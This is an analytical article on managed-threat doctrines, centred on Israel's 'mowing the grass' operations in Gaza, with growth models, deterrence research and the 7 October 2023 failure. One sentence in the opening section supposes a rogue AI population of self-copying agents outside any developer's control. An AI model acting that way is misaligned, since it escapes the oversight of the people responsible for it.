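# Managed-threat doctrines in counterterrorism and organized crime policing

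## What it means to manage a threat instead of defeating it

A managed-threat doctrine is a policy that openly aims to hold an adversary at a tolerable level instead of defeating it. The adversary can be an armed group, a drug market, a street gang or a network of hackers. The government bombs it, arrests its members or shuts down its servers, expects it to recover, and plans to do the same again. The best-known case is Israel's "mowing the grass" in Gaza, where periodic military operations reduce the capacity of armed groups and win periods of quiet. Capacity means the people, weapons, money, skills or machines that let an adversary do harm. Some police forces reason similarly about drug dealing, and the same reasoning could extend to a rogue AI population, meaning AI agents that keep themselves running and make copies outside any developer's or operator's control.

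The definition includes "openly" because many governments fail to defeat an enemy, but far fewer say in advance that they don't expect to. Israel's leaders used the grass metaphor during the fighting of May 2021 knowing that the grass would soon grow back, according to Crisis Group's *From Gaza to peace with Palestinians, Israel has no long-term strategy* (2021), an opinion piece critical of the practice. Kirchofer (2017) is more sympathetic in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, presenting management as an alternative to fighting a costly war or ignoring the problem and hoping it goes away.

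### Defeat, settlement and relabelled failure

Defeat means ending an adversary's ability or will to continue, so that pressure can stop. Military usage is looser. The US Army's 2019 doctrine defines defeat as making a force incapable of achieving its objectives, and adds that defeat is "seldom permanent". Kevin Benson, a retired Army officer, quotes this definition in The Strategy Bridge's *Defining Defeat* and complains that the US armed forces have no joint one. The Army's definition is a less useful test than whether pressure can stop, because a group that loses half its rockets every two years would arguably be defeated every two years, and there would be no difference between defeating a threat and managing it.

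Defeat also depends on the other side. Marine Corps Gazette's *On Defeat Mechanisms* describes it as a process of change within the enemy, which an attacker can try to trigger but cannot guarantee short of complete destruction. This is a large part of the appeal of management, since a government can decide to blow up a weapons workshop but can't ensure that the people who built it will give up.

Degradation and containment describe what governments do to an adversary but leave the final aim open. Degradation is reducing what an adversary can do, in the expectation that it will rebuild. Containment is limiting where it operates or how far it grows, without removing it. Either can be a stage on the way to defeat. Benson gives "degrade and then defeat the Islamic State" as an example of the tasks that politicians set for officers. The presence of degradation in a plan is therefore weak evidence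 of the government's final aim, and what the government expects to do afterwards is better evidence.

A political settlement changes the terms of a dispute, usually by giving each side something, while management leaves them unchanged. *Mowing the Grass* (2013), by the Israeli scholars Inbar and Shamir, sets out the grass-mowing doctrine from the premise that the conflict is intractable and that force cannot achieve "impossible political goals". Kirchofer is more hopeful. He thinks that suppressing violence for years can help make a settlement possible, though he warns that the threat will probably return if whatever drives people to terrorism remains. They disagree about whether management replaces a settlement or allows time for one, which affects how to judge a quiet decade in which nobody negotiated.

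Relabelled failure is harder to identify. A government sets out to win, does not win, and later says it only ever wanted to keep the enemy weak. Benson's essay shows how vague aims make relabelling easy, though in its example the new label was victory. In December 2018 President Trump announced that the United States had defeated the Islamic State in Syria, but in October 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper still gave the group's "enduring defeat" as the goal of US policy. Benson was at the headquarters of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, around the time of Trump's announcement. He asked how the command defined defeat and measured progress, and got no answers. Without a criterion fixed beforehand, officials could describe the same facts as victory, unfinished business or successful containment.

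In practice, dates and budgets help identify a real managed-threat doctrine, which has a stated ceiling before the campaign starts and resources for the next round. Some cases remain doubtful. Kirchofer cites the historian Avi Shlaim, who argues that Israel has long followed a strategy of wearing down Arab hopes of victory, "conscious or not". If nobody consciously chose it, the strategy isn't a doctrine in the sense used here, although its results are still evidence about whether the method works.

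### Three ways it could work

The most direct mechanism is to reduce the adversary's capacity, for example by destroying its rockets. This works even on an adversary that nobody can persuade, but the effect wears off as the adversary rebuilds.

Deterrence leaves an opponent's capacity for violence in place and tries to influence the decision to use it. Deterrence by punishment relies on the fear of retaliation, while deterrence by denial discourages attacks by making them unlikely to succeed. Cumulative deterrence is the repeated use of force to lengthen the time between rounds of violence, without expecting to prevent every round. Kirchofer connects the three by explaining that no state can guard every possible target, so it punishes the attacks that get through. Over many years, the attackers and, perhaps more importantly, their supporters stop believing that violence will bring them what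 they want. Punishing individual attacks thus comes to work as deterrence by denial against the whole project. Kirchofer reports the view of Shmuel Bar, an Israeli academic with a security background, that Israel tolerates less violence after each round with Hamas. This leads to the fairly risky prediction that successive rounds should bring less violence.

Deterrence aims to keep an adversary from doing something, while compellence uses pressure to make it do something, such as disarm or police its own territory. Kirchofer considers compellence much harder, because compliance is visible and humiliating and may invite further demands. A group that is deterred can claim it never meant to attack. This gives managers a reason to seek restraint instead of disarmament, though the group then keeps its weapons.

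Deterrence of this kind is incomplete even when it works. *Deterrence Through Response Curves*, a study of violence between Israel and Gaza from 2007 to 2017, models both sides as punishing attacks to keep their threats credible. The punishment discourages larger attacks and produces lulls, but the data show very frequent exchanges that killed few people. In 2017, Kirchofer counted the mostly quiet Gaza border as a success for deterrence while noting that Hamas was still well armed with rockets. Such quiet could mean either that the group was deterred or that it was preparing for a later attack.

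Steering, the remaining mechanism, tries to change what the adversary does with its capacity. Police can put the most pressure on the most damaging conduct, which gives offenders a reason to switch to something less harmful. The UK Drug Policy Commission's *Refocusing drug-related law enforcement to address harms* (2009) proposed organising drug enforcement around the damage drugs do to individuals and communities, which is the core of harm reduction policing.

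Steering is an attempt to use displacement, the movement of crime or violence to another place, method or group after enforcement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five ways offenders adapt: changing the time, place, target, tactic or type of offence. The guide calls displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the old one, as when robbers turn to petty theft or a drug market leaves a residential street for a remote area. Displacement can also be benign when it leaves fewer crimes overall, as when a police operation prevents 100 crimes in one district and causes 50 in the next. It is malign when offenders move to more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims. The guide distinguishes displacement from replacement, which is closer to regrowth because new offenders take over from those the police arrested.

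A 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, found displacement in 26 percent of the instances where evaluators had looked for it. In 27 percent, crime also fell in places or ways that the project had not targeted. These figures suggest that enforcement does more than move crime around, but they come from projects that reduced opportunities for ordinary crime. An organised group with a budget and a cause has more reason to search for another way in. Kirchofer accepts that denial often shifts attacks to softer targets, and sees this as a serious limit on guarding targets one by one.

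### A simple model of cutting and regrowth

Suppose an adversary's capacity multiplies by *g* each year when left alone, and each strike removes a fraction *d* of it. Call the capacity just before a strike K. The strike leaves (1 − d)K. After T years of regrowth the capacity is (1 − d)K × g^T. The peak stays level if this equals K again, which requires g^T = 1/(1 − d), or

T = ln(1/(1 − d)) / ln(g).

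If capacity grows 40 percent a year (g = 1.4) and each strike destroys half of it (d = 0.5), the interval between strikes is about 2.1 years. This is the adversary's doubling time, since one doubling undoes one halving. An adversary whose capacity quadruples every year doubles it in six months, so the defender has to strike every six months. If capacity grows 40 percent a year but the defender can see only half of it, a strike that destroys half of what is visible destroys a quarter of the total, and the interval drops to about ten months.

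| Growth factor per year (g) | Fraction removed per strike (d) | Interval that keeps the peak level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 2.1 years |
| 1.4 | 0.25 | 10 months |
| 4 | 0.50 | 6 months |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.5 months |

With g = 1.4 and d = 0.5, a defender who strikes every three years instead of every 2.1 lets the peak rise by 37 percent per cycle, so that after five cycles it is nearly five times as high. Striking every year would shrink the peak by 30 percent a year, and the adversary would eventually vanish. In this model, then, a defender who can manage a threat can also defeat it by striking a little more often. This fails in practice, most likely because *d* doesn't stay constant, as survivors are harder to find than the people the defender caught first. Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman of the Naval Postgraduate School modelled a best case for counterinsurgency, and even there good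 intelligence might contain an insurgency without defeating it, according to INFORMS's *Mathematical Model Shows Why Defeating Insurgent Groups Like Taliban is So Difficult* (2009).

The formula also leaves out people's decision whether to rebuild, treating regrowth as automatic. *Mowing the grass* (Gibilisco 2023) models the cycle as a game in which a group chooses in each period whether to invest in capacity, and the government sees the choice before deciding whether to attack. Capacity persists until the government destroys it, and the game never ends. Gibilisco asks why either side would play this way when the group knows that the government will destroy what it builds, and the government knows that the group will rebuild.

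Three patterns can sustain themselves. In the first, the group never builds up its strength because the government always attacks a strong group. In the second, the group always builds and the government never attacks. In the third, the mowing pattern, both sides act unpredictably. The government attacks often enough to make the group indifferent between building and not building, and the group rebuilds slowly enough, on average, to make an attack worthwhile. This produces cycles of violence even when neither side seeks revenge or misunderstands the other.

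Restricting a group's supplies can increase terrorism. If outsiders make weapons more expensive, for instance with a blockade, a group in the mowing pattern keeps building only if government attacks become rarer. The new balance therefore has fewer government attacks, and the group's capacity survives longer once acquired, which produces more high-capacity terrorism in the long run. Gibilisco calibrated the model to data on rockets fired from Gaza and found what he calls a peace-making dilemma. Changing the government's incentives makes comparatively little difference to the long-term conflict, while changing the group's incentives to acquire capacity increases either high-capacity terrorism or government attacks. The result holds within the mowing pattern, but a large enough change might push the two sides into a different one.

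### Four conditions

The arithmetic works only under four conditions, which are the tests for each case, from Gaza to the takedown of criminal servers.

Gibilisco assumes that the defender can see capacity. The ten-month figure above describes a mild failure of that assumption, because it supposes that fighters and weapons move between the hidden half and the visible half. A defender who keeps to the 2.1-year schedule then at least sees the peaks rising and can speed up. If the hidden fighters and weapons stay hidden, the visible half returns to the same peak every time and the schedule looks correct, while the hidden half doubles every 2.1 years and reaches sixteen times its original size after four cycles.

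Managing a threat depends on the adversary regrowing more slowly than the defender can notice the growth, agree on a response, prepare it and carry it out. A government that needs a year to do this can comfortably handle an adversary that grows 40 percent a year. If the adversary quadruples every year, the government would have to destroy three quarters of the adversary's capacity each time just to keep it level. If it destroys half, the adversary's peak capacity doubles every year.

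Every managed-threat doctrine accepts some residual risk, the danger that remains after protective measures. Accepting it makes sense only if the society can absorb the worst attack that the tolerated capacity allows, and recover in time for the next round. The formula tracks capacity, but harm need not follow capacity smoothly. A group may use its stock in small attacks over ten years or save it for a single large one, and its capacity could look much the same in both cases until the large attack.

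Finally, the defender must be able to keep going indefinitely. In *Mowing the grass in Gaza*, Inbar and Shamir expect a war of attrition to be Israel's long-term fate, and say it requires military readiness, a willingness to use force intermittently and a resilient home front. An adversary can return after a bad decade, but a defender who halves a threat growing at 40 percent a year and then stops acting for five years, because of an election, a budget crisis or another war, will face a peak 2.7 times the old one.

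## Israel's "mowing the grass" in Gaza, 2002 to 2021

Inbar and Shamir's article on mowing the grass, published online in 2013 and in print in 2014, described and defended a way of fighting that Israel had already used for about a decade. Their cases were a 2002 operation in the West Bank, the 2006 war against the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and operations in Gaza in 2008–09 and 2012.

In the Middle East Forum's *Did Israel Weaken Hamas?*, Inbar explains that Israeli leaders had given up on changing the goals of Hezbollah and of Hamas, the Islamist movement that has ruled Gaza since 2007. Force could still destroy rockets and tunnels and kill commanders, so Israel would tolerate some fire, launch a large operation when the attacks became too serious, and stop without removing the group. The operation was also meant to make Hamas more cautious for a while. Inbar and Shamir wrote during the 2014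 war that "buying time is a legitimate goal."

Inbar also thinks quiet periods are valuable in themselves, because Israel's continued existence reminds its enemies that their plan isn't working. He calls the approach a mirror image of Hamas's *muqawama*, or patient resistance. But both sides count survival as success, so it's hard to see what would convince either that it was losing.

Inbar and Shamir's practical reason for leaving Hamas in power was that the alternatives were Israeli rule, a more radical group or chaos. Inbar added that the Israeli government wanted a weakened Hamas to rule Gaza because separating Gaza from the West Bank weakened the Palestinian national movement. If so, defeating Hamas would have had a political disadvantage for Israel even if the army could have done it easily.

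### The operations

In spring 2002, after months of suicide bombings, Israel launched Operation Defensive Shield, in which troops re-entered the Palestinian cities of the West Bank to arrest or kill militants and seize weapons. About 30 Israeli soldiers died in the operation. According to a UN report, about 500 Palestinians died in the reoccupied areas between early March and early May.

The army kept its access to those cities afterwards, and its approach in the West Bank became a variant of the doctrine that relied on continuous presence and frequent arrests. In the simple model of cutting and regrowth, removing 5 percent of a group's capacity every eight weeks is enough to offset growth of 40 percent a year. Arrests also produce information about who remains, which air strikes mostly don't. This approach requires a permanent military presence among a hostile population, and Palestinians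 have to live under it. Israel gave up this option in Gaza when it withdrew its soldiers and settlers in 2005. Hamas seized the territory from its rival Fatah in June 2007, and Israel's large operations followed.

| Operation | Length | Palestinian deaths | Deaths on the Israeli side | Time until the next large operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead, 2008–09 | 23 days | about 1,400 | 13 | 3.8 years |
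| Pillar of Defense, 2012 | 8 days | about 170 | 6 | 1.6 years |
| Protective Edge, 2014 | 50 days | over 2,000 | 72 | 6.7 years |
| Guardian of the Walls, 2021 | 11 days | about 260 | 13 | – |

The political scientist Flibbert lists Israel's stated aims for Cast Lead as ending the rocket fire, stopping weapons from entering Gaza and restoring the credibility of Israeli deterrence. Pillar of Defense had similar aims but no ground invasion.

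Israel launched Operation Protective Edge on 8 July 2014, after Hamas operatives abducted and murdered three Israeli teenagers, Israel arrested Hamas leaders across the West Bank, and Gazan groups fired more than 80 rockets in one day. The Combating Terrorism Center's *A Classical Analysis of the 2014 Israel-Hamas Conflict* describes the operation's strategic purpose as restoring the status quo, and the Israeli government's formula was that quiet would be met with quiet. Hamas, whose supply routes Egypt's new government had cut, wanted to change the status quo and demanded an airport, a seaport and free movement to the West Bank. According to Shamir and Hecht's *Gaza 2014* (2014), Israel wore down Hamas's military capabilities while Hamas tried to exhaust Israeli civilians psychologically.

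Inbar wrote that Israel destroyed a third of Hamas's rockets, most of its rocket workshops and probably most of its 32 attack tunnels, and killed about 1,000 fighters. He concluded that Hamas had lost because it accepted a ceasefire that ignored most of its demands. He was less sure about deterrence, since Hamas had refused a ceasefire for weeks, which suggested to him that the operation had not hurt it enough. He also conceded that leaving Hamas in control of Gaza conflicted with the aim of long-term deterrence. Surveys after the war found more Palestinian support for Hamas than ever. This fits the doctrine's premise that force doesn't reduce motivation, but it could also mean that force increases it.

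Inbar and Shamir counted just over 1,500 rockets in ten days of the 2014 war, or about 150 a day. In May 2021 the Israeli military counted more than 4,000 in eleven days, or over 360 a day, more than double the 2014 rate.

If cumulative deterrence worked as its defenders hoped, successive rounds of fighting should have become less violent or less frequent. The 2014 war was deadlier than either of the two before it, and the gaps between rounds show no clear trend. Lieberman (2025), writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, counts all four Gaza campaigns as failures of strategic deterrence and argues that ground wars did more to change the behaviour of the Palestine Liberation Organization after 1982 and Hezbollah after 2006. This is a fair objection to the view that the operations would change Hamas's long-term strategy. Inbar and Shamir promised only temporary quiet, so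 their argument should be judged by whether the operations produced it.

### What happened between the operations

The most detailed evidence comes from *Deterrence Through Response Curves*, by the economist Eli Berman and three colleagues. They used daily UN security reports from 2007 to 2017, which time attacks to within about five minutes, and grouped the attacks into episodes that ended after 48 hours without violence. Their April 2024 draft gives 1,266 episodes in the introduction and 1,168 in the tables and conclusion. The count depends heavily on how they link attacks in different parts of Gaza. When they treat the whole territory as one zone, they get 489 longer episodes, or about one every eight days.

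Under the paper's preferred coding, more than half of the episodes lasted less than five hours, and the average episode killed 0.9 Gazans and 0.02 Israelis. About a third involved only Israeli attacks, often small-arms fire during incursions, and 14 percent involved only Gazan attacks, mostly rockets that landed in open fields.

A response curve gives the average damage that one side inflicts in reply to each level of damage it has just suffered. Berman and his colleagues measured damage by the casualties that each type of weapon typically causes, counting an injury as a fifth of a death. Both sides' curves slope upwards, meaning that each side replies to bigger attacks with bigger attacks, as a side trying to deter its opponent would. But neither curve starts at zero, because each side sometimes attacks when it has just suffered no damage.

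If one side carries out an unusually damaging attack, the replies shrink because the curves are fairly flat, and the exchange settles to a low level within days. If all violence stops, one side eventually attacks anyway, the other replies, and the exchange climbs back to the same low level. At that level, an average Israeli action does about 0.15 units of damage and an average Gazan action about 0.015. The authors call this incomplete deterrence.

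The simplest version of the model assumes that each side reacts only to the latest attack. This doesn't fit the data, particularly for Gazan groups, which responded about as strongly to the previous Israeli action as to the latest one. Adding earlier attacks to the model barely changes the level at which violence settles, so the overall conclusions probably still hold.

The dataset is an unreliable record of the death toll. It lists 38 Israeli deaths over more than eleven years, while Inbar gives 72 for the 2014 war alone, so it must omit most of the soldiers who died inside Gaza. The estimates also exclude the three large operations, which the paper treats as planned campaigns rather than replies to particular attacks, so the finding of incomplete deterrence applies only to the years between those operations.

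The draft compares attacks in the 30 days before and after the mowing operations of 2008, 2012 and 2014. In total, attacks by Gazan groups fell from 547 to 258, while Israeli attacks rose from 267 to 383. Some of the Gazan decline would probably have happened anyway, because Israel launched operations when fire was unusually heavy. A month is also too short to show how quickly Hamas rebuilt.

### Iron Dome, and a result that changed

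Iron Dome is Israel's short-range missile defence system, in service since 2011. It tracks incoming rockets and fires interceptors at those heading for populated areas. In theory it should deter attacks as well as protect people, since a rocket that probably won't hit anything is less worth firing. Large operations should also deter attacks by destroying rockets, because a group with fewer of them has to take greater risks to do the same damage.

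In the April 2024 draft, Berman and his colleagues found that after each of the three operations, Gazan groups did less damage in reply to any given Israeli attack. The change was statistically significant for 2012 and 2014 but not for Cast Lead. Iron Dome produced no visible shift, which the researchers called surprising.

The National Bureau of Economic Research published a later version in December 2024. According to its abstract, missile defence made the Gazan response less aggressive, "as predicted by theory". The abstract does not mention any effect of the operations. The two versions have the same four authors and cover the same conflict and years, but their results on Iron Dome are opposite.

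Neither result is strong evidence yet. Iron Dome was introduced only once, and the 2012 operation followed less than two years later, so a modest change of method could easily change which of the two appears responsible. The finding of frequent, low-level violence is much more reliable because it appears in both versions and in the raw data.

Haushofer and colleagues concluded in 2010 that Israeli attacks led to escalation instead of incapacitating Palestinian groups, and similar studies found reactions lasting more than a month. Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2025), in *Timing is Everything*, show that grouping fast exchanges into fixed days or weeks can overstate or understate a response, or even reverse its sign. This may explain why older and newer studies disagree, although the older ones also covered an earlier period and included the West Bank.

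Iron Dome made rocket fire easier for Israelis to live with. Inbar writes that it let most of the country function almost normally in 2014, except near the Gaza border, where residents faced mortars and tunnels that it could not stop. Hamas responded by building a larger, longer-range arsenal. *From Iron to Gold*, a comparison of Iron Dome with the US Strategic Defense Initiative, found that adversaries mostly respond to missile defence with more offensive weapons, because these are cheaper than the defences against them.

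### Could a blockade make things worse?

In 2014, Inbar and Shamir expected Hamas's isolation to slow its rebuilding. But in the mowing pattern of Gibilisco's game-theoretic model, making capacity more expensive leads to more high-capacity terrorism.

A simplified version of the group's decision, much cruder than Gibilisco's model, shows how. The group pays *c* to build capacity and earns *b* in every period that the capacity survives. It values the next period at *D* times the present one. If *s* is the chance of surviving a period without an attack, capacity is worth

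W = s(b + D × W).

The group is indifferent between building and not building when W equals the cost *c*. Putting *c* in place of W and rearranging gives

s = c/(b + D × c).

If b = 1, D = 0.9 and building costs 2, the group is indifferent when capacity has a 71 percent chance of surviving each period, so the government attacks with a probability of 29 percent. If a blockade raises the cost to 4, the survival chance has to rise to 87 percent, and the attack probability falls to 13 percent. Capacity then lasts an average of 7.7 periods before an attack, up from 3.5.

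The government could instead keep attacking at the old rate. In the example, capacity would then still be worth 2 and cost 4, so the group would stop building. This is the pattern in Gibilisco's game where the group never builds, and a government that can make the threat believable should prefer it. The mowing cycle appears when attacks burden the government too much for it to commit to them every time. A tight enough blockade would also work. With these numbers, building is never worthwhile if it costs more than 10, even if the government never attacks. A blockade is dangerous when it makes weapons expensive but still affordable.

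A second odd implication of Gibilisco's model is that foreign criticism and military casualties could reduce violence in the long run. If attacking brings the government more of either, the group builds capacity less often, which means less high-capacity terrorism and longer gaps between attacks. Both results require the two sides to adjust quite precisely to each other, and it is unclear whether real governments and armed groups do.

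The long gap after 2014 fits both views, because the next operation would be delayed either by slow rebuilding or by a government that tolerated a rebuilt arsenal for longer. The size of the arsenal distinguishes them. If Israel destroyed a third of Hamas's rockets in 2014, growth of just over 6 percent a year would have restored the stock by 2021, ignoring the rockets that Hamas fired. The much higher rate of fire in 2021 suggests that the arsenal had grown faster than that. This is only one interval, though, and Hamas may have chosen to fire a larger share of its rockets.

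### The critics and the replies

T. X. Hammes, a strategist at the US National Defense University, thought mowing the grass had been a logical choice but was becoming outdated. In *Israel and the Demise of “Mowing the Grass”* (War on the Rocks, 2014), he argued that because Iron Dome kept Israeli civilians fairly safe, foreign attention had moved to whether Israel's response was proportionate. By early August 2014, Hamas's thousands of rockets had killed three civilians in Israel, and 64 Israeli soldiers had died, most of them inside Gaza. Over 1,800 Palestinians had been killed, between 50 and 82 percent of them civilians.

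Hammes expected technology to make this worse. Cheap autonomous drones would let Hamas hit parked aircraft, headquarters and military vehicles. If it chose such targets, Israel would find it harder to justify operations that killed many civilians, and might lose more soldiers fighting in Gaza's streets than it lost to Hamas's attacks. This argument depends on Hamas preferring military targets, which Hammes presented as one possibility. If Hamas used better weapons on civilians instead, he thought foreign governments would support even more aggressive mowing. He also asked what justified the humanitarian harm of a blockade that had failed to keep out the materials for thousands of rockets.

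In *The Tradeoff between Force and Casualties* (2010), the Israeli scholar Yagil Levy argued that democracies reluctant to lose soldiers use more firepower, which shifts the danger to civilians on the other side. Ben Reiff, then a student at the London School of Economics, later connected this argument to mowing the grass. Reiff reports Levy's figures as six Palestinian civilian deaths for every Israeli soldier's death in the first intifada, the uprising that began in 1987, and 86 in Cast Lead.

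These ratios are sensitive to the count of civilians. Good Authority, a political science publication, gives 33 to one for an earlier round in which nine soldiers and 295 Palestinian civilians died. Nine soldiers also died in Cast Lead, where a ratio of 86 would imply about 770 civilian deaths, so the difference probably comes from competing classifications of the same dead. For 2014, Good Authority gives 17 to one, from 44 soldiers and 761 civilians. The ratio fell because soldier deaths rose proportionally more than civilian deaths, which complicates a simple account of ever greater risk transfer.

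Legal scholars disagreed about how much risk soldiers should accept to spare civilians. Bohrer and Osiel's *Proportionality in Military Force* sets out three positions. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, writing on Israel's code of military ethics, put soldiers' safety first. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer gave priority to civilians of any nationality, and David Luban valued soldiers' and civilians' lives equally. Critics blamed the Israeli code's emphasis on protecting soldiers for the high civilian toll of Cast Lead. However, armed groups deliberately place fighters among civilians, where house-to-house combat may spare residents but kills more troops.

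MERIP's *Israel's Operation Mow the Lawn* (2012) objects to the metaphor and calls that year's operation a war of choice. It quotes a supporter of Israel who said of Cast Lead that "every once in a while you have to mow the lawn". The phrase describes the killing of over 1,400 people as maintenance. The complaint has substance, because those who defend a doctrine of repeated operations must justify the deaths by a few years of reduced danger.

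On civilian deaths, Inbar replied that Israel had identified half of the roughly 2,000 Palestinians killed in 2014 as Hamas operatives, a ratio he considered better than the American record in Iraq or Afghanistan. He blamed much of the criticism on Hamas's manipulation of the media. His estimate is at the bottom of Hammes's range for civilian deaths. Even if it is right, an overall ratio does not settle whether the attacks were lawful, because the law of war requires weighing the expected civilian harm of each attack against its expected military advantage. Inbar also worried that sparing high-rise buildings and mosques that Hamas used might look weak and damage deterrence.

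Inbar and Shamir told the Israeli right that outsiders could not remove a movement with deep roots in Gaza, and the left that Hamas rejected any settlement that would end the conflict. Inbar (2016) repeated the first point against proposals for a "once-and-for-all" operation. It is a strong argument against expecting an easy victory, but it doesn't show that mowing could go on indefinitely. Inbar and Shamir accepted in their original article that the strategy might become outdated if armed groups acquired state-like features or stronger capabilities.

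By 2021 Hamas, which governed Gaza, could fire far more rockets in a day than before. Tikvah's *How Continuing to Mow the Grass Might Lead to Israel's Reoccupation* (2021) argued that the strategy might soon stop working, and that Israel's only feasible alternative would be to reoccupy part or all of Gaza. In JNS's *Ten lessons of the recent Gaza war*, Inbar reported that most Israelis had wanted the May operation to continue until it crushed Hamas, despite the expected casualties. He still advised leaders against this, and Israel left Hamas in power, changing its policy only after the attack of 7 October 2023.

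## The 7 October 2023 attack and what it showed about the doctrine

On the morning of 7 October 2023, thousands of Hamas fighters attacked southern Israel from Gaza under cover of heavy rocket fire. They broke through the border fence or flew over it on hang gliders, knocked out surveillance cameras and overwhelmed the soldiers there. *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* (Goldenberg, 2025) reports that most of the killing and kidnapping took place in the first three hours, when the attackers met little resistance.

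The attackers killed around 1,200 people, about 800 of them civilians, according to Israeli tallies in *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'* (Connor, 2025). They also took 251 hostages. In the four large Gaza operations from 2008 to 2021, a total of 104 people had died on the Israeli side.

Israel's response has killed more than 74,800 people in Gaza, according to Health Ministry figures in Newsday's *Israel says it killed a top Hamas militant in Gaza strike* (2026). That is roughly twenty times the Palestinian deaths in the four earlier operations. The ministry is part of the Hamas-run government, but outside observers generally consider its totals reliable. It doesn't separate civilians from fighters, but reports that women and children make up around half of the dead.

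### What the army expected

The Israeli military released summaries of its investigations in February 2025. The Media Line's *IDF Review Outlines Chain of Failures on October 7* recounts how the next chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, then had a panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman check the quality of the investigations. The panel's findings came out that November.

According to the February findings, which Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* summarises, army officers believed after the operation of May 2021 that they had deterred Hamas and dealt with its tunnels. They ranked Gaza as a secondary threat, behind Iran and Hezbollah, and expected mainly rockets and mortars from it. Israel had built the border barrier to control mass protests and stop small infiltrations. The planners' worst case was a ground attack from up to eight points, but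 Goldenberg reports that Hamas had more than 60 attack routes.

The army had also misread the May 2021 fighting. It later concluded that Hamas came out of it more confident and with greater operational capability. The Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar had begun planning the attack as early as 2017, so Israel's large mowing operation in 2021 took place in the middle of the preparations and did not stop them.

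### What the army saw

Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, describe warnings the army received from young female conscripts who watched the border through surveillance cameras. In the summer of 2023, the conscripts saw Hamas members openly practising how to destroy border posts and attack mock-ups of Israeli tanks. One observer, Noa Melman, wrote three reports about unusual training close to the barrier. Career intelligence officers decided that Hamas was keeping up its fighters' skills and morale, and the senior intelligence officer of Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, dismissed the reports as alarmist.

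Israeli intelligence had also obtained Hamas's plan for the attack about a year in advance and code-named it "Jericho Wall". The plan included details of army positions and communications hubs near Gaza, but analysts treated it as an aspiration. The night before the attack, Hamas fighters switched their phones to Israeli SIM cards, and nobody raised the alarm.

Turgeman's panel reviewed 25 inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. According to Lappin (2025), in *‘Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness’*, it concluded that the army had information that "could and should have led to an alert". 7 October therefore fits poorly with models of mowing such as Gibilisco's, in which the defender can see the adversary's capacity. Israel underestimated the size of Hamas's force but saw much of it, and made a larger mistake about what Hamas intended to do.

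Hamas encouraged that mistake. It knew that Israel listened to phones in Gaza and had tried to spare the mobile network in earlier rounds of fighting. Jones and Pinfold think Hamas operatives probably used their calls to tell the eavesdroppers what they expected to hear, that the group was hostile but unwilling to risk a war. The army's investigators also concluded that Hamas had systematically deceived Israel.

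Quiet is poor evidence of deterrence when the adversary knows that the defender treats it as a sign of deterrence. Suppose an analyst in 2022 put the odds at 9:1 that Hamas was deterred and not preparing a large attack. Both a deterred group and one planning a surprise would keep the border calm, so another calm month should leave the odds unchanged. Suppose also that a group preparing an attack is three times as likely as a deterred one to practice assaults on border posts, and four times as likely to have a detailed invasion plan. If the two signs are independent, together they reduce the odds to 3:4, making it more likely that Hamas is preparing an attack than that it is deterred. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the officers should have considered the signs together. Instead, they found an innocent explanation for each one separately and left their overall view unchanged.

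### A doctrine that needed warning every time

The Turgeman findings give some support to the doctrine's defenders. Israel had the information, and if it had reinforced the border in time, it could probably have stopped much of the attack and then begun another round of mowing. On this account, the doctrine was sound and the intelligence service failed.

A government that leaves an adversary able to mount a mass attack needs its warning system to work every time. Hamas nearly launched the offensive three times before 7 October but held back for unknown reasons, and Israeli intelligence worked this out only afterwards. A service that catches nine attempts in ten has a 34 percent chance of missing at least one of four.

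A large garrison around Gaza would have made Israel less dependent on warning, but years of apparent success made it seem unnecessary. According to Jones and Pinfold, the army had 32 battalions in the West Bank on the eve of the attack and only two around Gaza.

The doctrine probably also weakened the warning system. Operations like the one in 2021 were partly meant to make Hamas more cautious, so officers had a ready explanation for the calm that followed. Mowing also requires long lists of targets. Jones and Pinfold describe how reforms after the 2006 Lebanon war directed military intelligence towards finding targets for combat units and away from patient work on what enemies were planning. Southern Command had no current assessments of known Hamas commanders. One intelligence officer recalled that the service knew about every barrel of fuel that reached Iraq and Syria but nothing about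 the hundreds of elite Hamas fighters who came out of Khan Yunis in southern Gaza.

Hanan Shai, a retired colonel who worked on the inquiry into the 2006 war, makes a similar complaint in Lappin's article. He thinks the army failed because it had adopted a doctrine of deterrence instead of decisive victory and had come to see war as working through databases of targets. He also thinks commanders, not intelligence officers, are responsible for explaining the situation they face. His criticism of target lists fits the army's own findings, but those findings don't show that a doctrine of decisive victory would have worked better in Gaza, where Inbar and Shamir had given reasons to doubt that such a victory was possible.

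### Whether mowing ever deterred Hamas

Elli Lieberman's *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023*, published by INSS, makes the more radical argument that Israel had never deterred Hamas. Lieberman thinks that only a ground campaign aimed at Hamas's whole strategy would have made Israel's threats credible, and that limited blows could not do so because Hamas could see Israel avoiding such a campaign. Iron Dome made the problem worse, because intercepting rockets demanded less of Israel than fighting that campaign. The two sides then settled into a contest of endurance, which Lieberman calls an attrition trap, and such a contest gives the weaker side its best chance of winning.

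Egypt is Lieberman's clearest supporting case. In the mid-1950s Israel responded to infiltration from Egyptian territory with raids, including a humiliating one on Gaza in February 1955. President Nasser thought Israel's threats of war were a bluff, and the infiltration continued. Israel then defeated Egypt in the Sinai in 1956. For the next eleven years Nasser avoided another war despite heavy pressure from other Arab governments, and admitted publicly that Egypt couldn't use force.

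But by Lieberman's own account, Israel's much greater victory in 1967 deterred Egypt only briefly. Egypt was also a state with an army and a capital to lose. The fighting since October 2023 is a more relevant test. Israel has waged a long ground war in Gaza, and Hamas still hasn't disarmed. Lieberman could reply that Israel stayed too long, because the theory also requires the defender to know when to stop and leave. This is sensible advice, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any failed ground war will look either too timid or too long.

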